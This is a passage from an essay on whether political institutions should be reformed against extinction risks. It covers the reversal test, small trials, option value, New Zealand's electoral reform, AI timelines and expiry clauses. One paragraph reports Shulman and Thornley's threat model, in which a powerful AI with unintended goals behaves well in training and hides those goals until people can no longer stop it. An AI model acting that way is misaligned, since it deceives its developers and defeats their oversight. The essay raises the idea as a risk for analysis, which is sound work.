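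Bostrom and Ord developed the test for a debate about enhancing human intelligence. They discuss several legitimate ways to pass it, three of which apply to political institutions.

**Adaptation.** Evolution has probably given the human heart about the right size for the body. Countries similarly tend to keep rules that work and drop those that fail, which is close to Burke's argument. But adaptations can become outdated. A taste for sugar helped people when food was scarce and harms them now that food is plentiful. Countries also adapt mainly to failures they survive, so they can learn how to regulate banks this way but not how to prevent extinction.

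**Transition costs.** The metric system is simpler than American units, yet switching might cost the United States more than it would gain. New voting rules would also require new equipment and retrained officials, and they would confuse some voters at first. These are mostly one-time costs, while the benefits of a good reform continue, so this objection is strongest against reforms that have small benefits or do not last long.

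A critic might object that a radical reform is too risky because it would do a little good if it works and a lot of harm if it fails. Suppose a new rule on nuclear launches has an 80% chance of reducing the annual risk of war by 0.1 percentage points, and a 20% chance of raising it by 0.3 points because it weakens deterrence. On average, the rule reduces the risk by 0.02 points. If the chance of failure is 30% instead, it raises the risk by 0.02 points. Uncertainty alone is no reason to keep the old rule, because the results could also be better than expected. The critic has to argue that the expected harm is larger than the expected benefit.

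Bostrom and Ord also offer a "double" version of the test, which helps separate status quo bias from transition costs. Suppose a parliament spends 20 days a year on catastrophic risks. Pressure from the news cycle then cuts this to 10, and parliament creates a committee that brings it back to 20. Years later the pressure disappears, so the total is about to rise to 30. Few people would abolish the committee just to keep the figure at 20. If 30 days are better than 20, creating the committee would probably have been a good idea even without the pressure.

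Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that the reversal test is less decisive for very large changes, since the best amount is more likely to lie within a wide range than within a narrow one. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they think, and that they overlook one way to give the explanation it requires. The test is also hard to apply to changes in kind rather than degree. A budget office can look further or less far ahead, but replacing elections with a lottery has no obvious opposite. Critics of a lottery may have status quo bias too, but this is hard to show with the test.

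### Three measures of how radical a reform is

People who call a reform radical may mean that it changes a great deal, that many people lose power, or that later generations could not easily undo it. A reform can be radical in one of these senses but not the others. The table compares four reforms, including the version of age-weighted voting described earlier, in which 40 of 100 voters are under 45 and receive double votes.

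| Reform | How much changes | Who loses power | How hard it is to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits of party promises | One report before each election | Nobody loses a vote or an office | Easy: a government can stop paying for the report |
| Requiring Congress to authorise a first nuclear strike | One presidential power | The president | Moderate: Congress can repeal the law, but may need to overcome a veto |
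| Age-weighted voting | One rule for counting votes | Everyone aged 45 or over | Hard: older people are 60% of voters but have only 43% of the votes |
| Yehezkel Dror's global directorate of technocrats | Almost all of world politics | Every national government and its voters | Nearly impossible: the directorate would have overwhelming military force |

Age-weighted voting takes influence from most voters and makes it harder for them to get it back. It looks modest if one considers only how much of the system it alters, since polling stations, parties and parliament would stay the same.

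The arguments of Burke and Popper depend most on how hard a reform is to undo. Both thought that people know too little to predict the effects of large changes, so it is important to be able to correct mistakes. A reform that changes a lot but ends automatically after five years may be safer than a small one that nobody can repeal. However, the reform's effects must be reversible too. If limiting the president's power led an enemy to attack, repealing the limit would not undo the war.

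By these measures, critics have a strong case against unequal votes and against Dror's directorate, which would need the concentrated power that Popper feared. Their case against audits, research offices and advisory assemblies is much weaker. Calling all the reforms radical hides these differences.

### Whether small trials answer both complaints

Some critics think the better-known reforms are not radical enough. ’t Hart compares Leigh's proposals for fixing elections to the end of Al Gore's *An Inconvenient Truth*, where some 200 pages on climate catastrophe are followed by advice to change light bulbs and turn down the heating. ’t Hart would like a plan to transform economies, ways of life and political institutions.

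A large danger does not necessarily require a large reform, because a small reform can have large effects. For example, a short law could end one person's power to start a nuclear war. ’t Hart's complaint is more convincing if it means that Leigh's reforms would have little effect on the danger. Both he and the conservatives could be right, because the danger may require large changes and people may know too little to make them safely.

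Small trials seem to address this objection. A country could introduce a reform in some places, measure the results, and extend it only if it worked. Suppose 200 towns agree to take part, and a lottery gives 100 of them a citizens' assembly on emergency planning. Two years later, 60 of the towns with assemblies have replaced their expired protective equipment, compared with 30 of the others. Chance alone would very rarely produce so large a difference. If the assemblies had had no effect or caused trouble, only 100 towns would have to close them.

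This largely answers Burke and Popper, because the reformers gain experience before they change the whole country. It answers ’t Hart only if successful trials lead to something larger. Alexander doubts that reform in small steps will get far enough, because some problems are so closely connected that solving one affects the others. He compares society to a climber who moves only uphill and so stops at the top of the nearest hill, even if there is a much higher mountain across the valley.

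Suppose one trial creates a research office that warns about pandemics, but officials ignore its reports. Another trial requires officials to respond to warnings, but no office exists to write them. The government abandons both reforms because each costs money and achieves nothing, although they might have worked well together. Votsis's claim that officials, parties and voters all need reform is plausible because reforming one group may likewise achieve little without reforming the others.

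Alexander proposes considering connected problems together without rebuilding all of society. A trial could therefore combine several reforms in a small area. One region might test the research office, the duty to respond and an audit of local parties' emergency plans together, while other regions tested each separately. Reformers could then find out which reforms depended on one another, and the rest of the country would keep its existing rules during the trial.

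Such trials can measure whether officials prepare for a disaster, but not whether they prevent extinction. They also take years, and some important powers cannot be divided between regions. A country has one nuclear command, so it cannot require the president to get Congress's consent in some regions and compare the results with the rest. It could run exercises to learn how quickly congressional leaders can meet and whether officers recognise a valid authorisation, but these cannot show how a hostile government would respond to the new law.

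## The argument that action must come before it is too late

Trials take years, and the danger may arrive before they finish. Votsis answers the charge of radicalism by arguing that some changes must come early because the cases he has in mind would end humanity.

If extinction is the only conclusive proof that the political system is broken, that proof will come too late for anyone to use. Any reform must therefore rest on weaker evidence than the proof wanted by people who say "if it ain't broke, don't fix it."

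### Where trial and error stops working

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, argues that people learned to handle danger from wild animals, car accidents, epidemics and wars, which happened many times and left survivors who could adjust. He argues that this reactive approach of seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it cannot work for an existential risk. Societies would have to foresee new threats and pay to prevent them before anyone had been hurt.

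His earliest man-made example is the first atomic bomb test, in 1945, which some people at the time worried might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but nobody could safely have found out by trying it, so the calculations had to be done first.

People can still learn from smaller events. Bostrom points out that small meteor impacts help scientists estimate the chance of a large one, although he thinks most of the serious existential risks have no such precedent. A leak that infects three laboratory workers can show which door failed, and the near misses described earlier led to similar lessons about warning systems. But people can learn from a small failure only about the causes it shares with a large one. An outbreak of ordinary influenza tests how fast hospitals report cases, but not whether they would recognise a pathogen designed to escape detection.

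AI may be a particularly hard case. Shulman and Thornley suggest that a powerful system with goals its developers did not intend would have reason to behave well in training and hide those goals until people could no longer stop it. A long run of good behaviour would then be weak evidence of safety.

### When an uncertain reform is worth adopting

The cost of waiting for proof does not make every reform a good bet. Take a reform with the same possible effects as the earlier rule on nuclear launches: a good one cuts annual risk by 0.1 percentage points and a bad one raises it by 0.3. If q is the chance that it is bad, the average change in annual risk, in percentage points, is

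0.3q − 0.1(1 − q) = 0.4q − 0.1.

The result is negative, meaning that the reform makes people safer on average, only if q, the chance of a bad reform, is below 25%. A greater danger does not change this limit. If both effects were ten times as large, the decision would matter more, but acting would still help on average only if q were below 25%.

Testing proposals before adopting them can improve the average result. Suppose there are 100 proposals, each with a 30% chance of being bad, and a trial that is right 80% of the time. About 56 of the 70 good proposals and 6 of the 30 bad ones would pass, so only about 10% of those that passed would be bad. Adopting all 100 untested would raise annual risk by an average of 0.02 points per proposal, while adopting only those that passed would lower it by an average of 0.038 points per proposal tested.

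Testing a reform before adopting it delays any protection it offers. If the chance of a bad reform starts at 20%, adopting it at once lowers annual risk by 0.02 points on average, while testing it first lowers the risk by 0.052 points a year once the trial is over. A two-year trial gives up 0.04 points of protection and then gains 0.032 points a year, so it makes up the loss a year and a quarter after it ends. A five-year trial takes about three years after it ends to make up its loss. If the main danger will come within three years, it is better to skip even the two-year trial. If the danger will last for decades, the trial is well worth the delay.

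These figures depend on a trial that can distinguish good reforms from bad ones, and nobody has such a trial for limits on nuclear launches. A trial no more accurate than a coin toss would only waste time.

A reform is easier to justify if people can undo it. Suppose a country can recognise a bad reform after two years and repeal it. Over 20 years, a good reform lowers the total risk by about 2 percentage points, while a bad one adds 0.6 points before its repeal. Acting now then lowers the risk on average unless the chance of a bad reform is above 77%. This assumes that the bad reform causes no catastrophe in its two years, and that the people who gained power from it don't block its repeal.

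### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists say that delaying an irreversible step has option value, meaning the value of keeping a choice open while more information arrives. (Environmental economists call this quasi-option value because they use "option value" for something else.) The idea goes back to *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974), which concluded that an efficient policy will often restrict activities whose environmental costs are uncertain.

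The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains option value with the example of a forest that a country can clear for farming now or later, but cannot restore once it is cleared. Suppose farming is worth 100, and the forest will turn out to be worth either 160 or 20, with equal chances. Keeping the forest forever is worth 90 on average, so clearing it now looks better. But a country that waits to learn the forest's value can keep it if it is worth 160 and farm the land otherwise. Waiting is therefore worth 130 on average, leaving aside the harvests missed in the meantime, and the option value is 30.

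Applied to politics, this is a reason to wait only if the danger does not grow or strike in the meantime. It seems to give Votsis's critics some support, because a voting rule that its beneficiaries can protect from repeal is hard to undo, like clearing the forest, and a country that waits can learn more before adopting one. But extinction would close every option. The OECD notes a similar conflict over global warming, where spending on control may be unrecoverable, but so may the warming that happens during a delay.

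The argument also applies to the technologies. In one of Bostrom's examples, Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half the vaccinated ones. They soon published the work. Researchers who delay publishing such a result can still release it later if it proves harmless, but once it is published they can't keep it from a terrorist who finds it useful.

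Waiting has value only if it brings information. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, separate cases in which people can learn without acting from those in which they learn only by acting. A company that wants to know whether there is oil off the California coast, for example, may have to drill a test well. Reformers, too, can learn much of what they need to know about institutions only by acting. To find out how randomly chosen citizens would handle a briefing on engineered pathogens, somebody has to set up an assembly and watch. Fisher and Hanemann accept that having to act in order to learn strengthens the case for doing something, but add that the right amount of action depends on how much is needed to get the information. One assembly might be enough to start with.

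### How long New Zealand took

New Zealand's change of voting system is one example of how quickly a democracy can reform part of its politics. According to the Electoral Commission's *A Royal Commission and two referendums*, the government set up a royal commission in 1985. In its report the following year, the commission recommended moving from first-past-the-post, in which the candidate with the most votes in each district wins, to a mixed-member proportional system, in which parties' shares of the vote determine their shares of the seats.

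Neither major party wanted this. The plan might have been dropped if the National Party had not promised a referendum in its 1990 manifesto, according to ACE Project, an online reference on elections. In the first referendum, in 1992, 84.7% voted for change. In a second, which was binding, 53.9% chose the new system in 1993. The number of district seats was falling from 99 to 65, so officials had to redraw the boundaries, and they finished in 1995, according to *The transition to MMP, 1993-1996*. The first election under the new rules was on 12 October 1996, about eleven years after the government set up the commission.

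Politics took up most of that time. The commission needed about a year and the preparations after the second vote about three, but six years passed between the report and the first referendum. A country whose main parties agreed from the start might finish in five years. New Zealand's parties could not have rushed the change through with a narrow majority, because a 1956 law required the support of either 75% of members of parliament or a majority in a referendum to change the voting system, according to Policy Options, a Canadian magazine.

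The new system began badly. Forming a coalition took two months, several members changed parties, and the coalition then collapsed. NZHistory reports that many people polled in the late 1990s wanted the old system back or a different one. But in another referendum in 2011, most voters chose to keep the new system. If New Zealand had made its final decision after one election, it might have dropped a reform that its voters later endorsed.

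### The time that AI may leave

A similar reform that began in January 2027 and took eleven years would first affect an election around 2038. Whether that would be early enough depends on how fast AI progresses, and forecasts differ. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 2050 from experts and 2047 from skilled forecasters for AI that outperforms even highly able professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming such AI arrives before 2100. In July 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first general AI system, defined differently, in October 2032. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher.

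These dates refer to different achievements, and none is a forecast of catastrophe. The experts' dates may also be too late, since the Forecasting Research Institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Still, the later dates would leave reformers time for a royal commission, while the earliest would come before the next general election in some countries.

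Some developers have asked for a slower pace. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

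A company can pause its own work within days, so a slowdown could allow time for political changes that take longer. A two-year slowdown would be long enough for the shorter trial in the example above. But a voluntary pause lasts only as long as companies want it to, and a company in the lead may favor a slowdown partly because it holds back its rivals.

Some political reforms could also take effect quickly. A law requiring Congress to authorise a first nuclear strike could apply as soon as it passed. Congress could revive the Office of Technology Assessment just by funding it, because the law that created it is still in force. A temporary citizens' assembly takes a year or two; Ireland's began work in 2016, and the abortion referendum that followed took place in May 2018. A new voting system takes much longer, and unequal votes or an upper house with a veto would require constitutional change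 in many countries, so these reforms could not help with a danger that arrives in 2028.

Slow reforms can still be worthwhile against a danger that persists. At the 0.1% annual risk used in earlier examples, the chance of extinction over 80 years is about 7.7%. A reform that halves the annual risk immediately reduces this to 3.9%, and one that takes eleven years to arrive reduces it to 4.4%. Delay makes little difference if the risk is spread evenly over many decades, as the risk from nuclear weapons might be, but if most of the risk falls in the next ten years, humanity could go extinct before the reform takes effect.

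### What else urgency supports

The need to act soon doesn't show which changes to make, so each proposal needs its own evidence that it would reduce the danger. The argument that "something must be done, and this is something" would justify a military coup as well as it would justify a research office or age-weighted voting.

The same urgency supports measures that don't change the political system. Shulman and Thornley list several, including strengthening the treaty that bans biological weapons, keeping AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons, and researching what happens inside AI models. Some are cheap. They cite Ord's recommendation to raise the biological weapons treaty's budget to $80 million a year, less than twice the cost of paying a 250-member citizens' assembly congressional salaries. They put the cost of their AI safety and governance measures at up to $10 billion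 over a decade.

Direct measures can also cover countries that domestic reforms can't. Suppose five countries can each build a dangerous AI system, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe and using it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one country uses a dangerous system is about 41%. If one country reforms its politics so well that it never makes this mistake, the chance is still 34%. A treaty that halved every country's chance of error would reduce it to 23%. Shulman and Thornley describe the underlying problem as a winner's curse, in which the developer that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to go ahead.

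Agreements between countries also make larger efforts affordable. A $1 trillion programme that reduced the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would fail Shulman and Thornley's cautious cost-benefit test for the United States alone, but it could pass if a group of countries shared the cost. Bostrom goes further, arguing that respect for national sovereignty cannot excuse failing to counter a major existential risk. Even elections that work well give voters in one country no authority to settle that question for another.

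The earlier reply that direct measures depend on domestic politics also applies to treaties. The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and the Senate rejected it three years later. This is a good reason to reform how a country makes and keeps international commitments, but a weaker reason to change how everyone votes, because a campaign for one treaty has to persuade only enough senators to approve it and may succeed years before a new electoral system could.

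### Whether tiny probabilities could justify anything

If extinction would be an almost unlimited loss, even a tiny chance of preventing it might seem to outweigh any ordinary harm. Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, notes that under many theories of value, relatively small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value. If the future could contain 10¹⁶ people, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a billion would save 10 million lives on average. A government might claim that this justified imprisoning thousands of innocent people.

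An article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) compares this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of eternal damnation outweighs what they give up by believing. The article also expresses doubt that humans could build a weapon capable of killing everyone, or that they would fail to recover from their mistakes.

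One answer is that extreme measures also carry a tiny chance of vast loss. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that a state with total surveillance might create pandemics to stay in power, and that vaccines and protective equipment could reduce the danger without such a state. If a drastic policy has a one in a billion chance of preventing extinction and an equal chance of causing it, the size of the future gives no reason to adopt it, and its ordinary harms are a reason to reject it.

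Shulman and Thornley set a firmer limit by basing policy on what living citizens would pay for their own safety. They think an argument based on the overwhelming value of future generations "overshoots", because it would have governments pay scientists large salaries to abandon slightly risky research, and cut pensions and medical care to fund small gains in safety. Voters would reject such a government. A policy based on citizens' own willingness to pay would not require these measures. At the lowest value of a life they use, a one in a billion reduction in the risk of global catastrophe would be worth about $1.3 million to Americans. That might fund a small study, but a police state would cost more.

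They also deny that the probabilities are tiny. They estimate the total risk from AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear war at almost 2% per decade, and people insure their houses against smaller risks than that.

### Thorstad's argument that high risk lowers the stakes

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that a higher risk of extinction can make reducing that risk less valuable for people who care mainly about the long future, though many people assume the opposite.

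His simplest model gives every century of human life the same value, v, and every century the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future after the present century begins is then

v(1 − r)/r.

If the risk of extinction is 20% per century, the expected value of humanity's future is only 4v, where v is the value of one century of human life, because humanity would probably not last long. At 0.1%, it is 999v. Halving this century's risk while leaving later risks unchanged is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. At the higher risk, the reduction is ten times as likely to prevent extinction, but the future it saves is worth only a tenth as much. Reducing this century's risk by a fixed amount, such as one percentage point, is worth less when the initial risk is higher.

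The result changes if humanity is in a "time of perils", a short dangerous period before a much safer one. With a 20% risk in each of two centuries and 0.1% afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16 centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, the figure falls to 2.8 centuries. Thorstad gives the example of a person with a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend, who should do a great deal to survive it. If the same daily risk lasted a year, the person would almost certainly die whatever they did, so they should try to enjoy the time they had.

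Thorstad doubts that politics will end the dangerous period. He accepts that citizens' assemblies and commissioners for future generations can make governments more patient, but thinks voters would probably reject a system much more patient than they are. He considers international unity worthwhile but far from enough. Several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so unity would increase the number of people their governments care about by at most a factor of twenty.

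This is a serious problem for anyone who defends political safeguards by pointing to trillions of future lives while also claiming that extinction is likely in every century. It weakens Votsis's argument much less, because that argument requires only that extinction would be terrible and that some changes could make it less likely. Thorstad accepts that the benefits to people alive today may justify the cost of some measures. Reducing the risk over the next decade by 0.1 percentage points would save about the same number of living Americans whether the initial risk is 2% or 10%.

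Under his model, reformers also have a reason to prefer safeguards that last. If the risk is 20% per century, halving it in this century alone is worth half a century of human life, while halving it in every century is worth five centuries. A lasting institution could in principle reduce the risk in every century, whereas a single shipment of vaccines could not. But no institution described so far has come close to lasting for centuries, and several did not survive a change of government.

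### Expiry dates and reviews

Entrenching a safeguard, which means making it hard for later majorities to change, lets it do good for longer. But if reformers wrote the safeguard in a hurry, entrenchment also prolongs the harm from any mistakes they made.

An expiry clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. A review clause requires someone to examine the law by a certain date but leaves it in force. Britain's Fixed-term Parliaments Act of 2011, which limited the prime minister's power to call early elections, required a review in 2020, and parliament repealed it in 2022. Expiry clauses don't always lead to serious reconsideration. The US Congress gave 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act an end date of 2005, then extended them and made 14 permanent in 2006.

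The choice between the two clauses should depend on which mistake would be worse. An expiry clause suits a reform whose chance of being bad is close to the 25% limit, or one that gives some people extra power, such as age-weighted voting, provided everyone has an equal vote on renewing it. Emergency powers need the same protection for the reasons given earlier.

An expiry date could do more harm than good for a research office or a pandemic stockpile. If a safeguard comes up for renewal every five years and has a 90% chance of surviving each vote, it has about a 73% chance of lasting 20 years and a 39% chance of lasting 50. Legislators could let it lapse without deciding that it had failed, because nothing had happened and they were busy with something else. With a public review instead of an expiry date, the safeguard stays in place unless legislators openly vote to abolish it.
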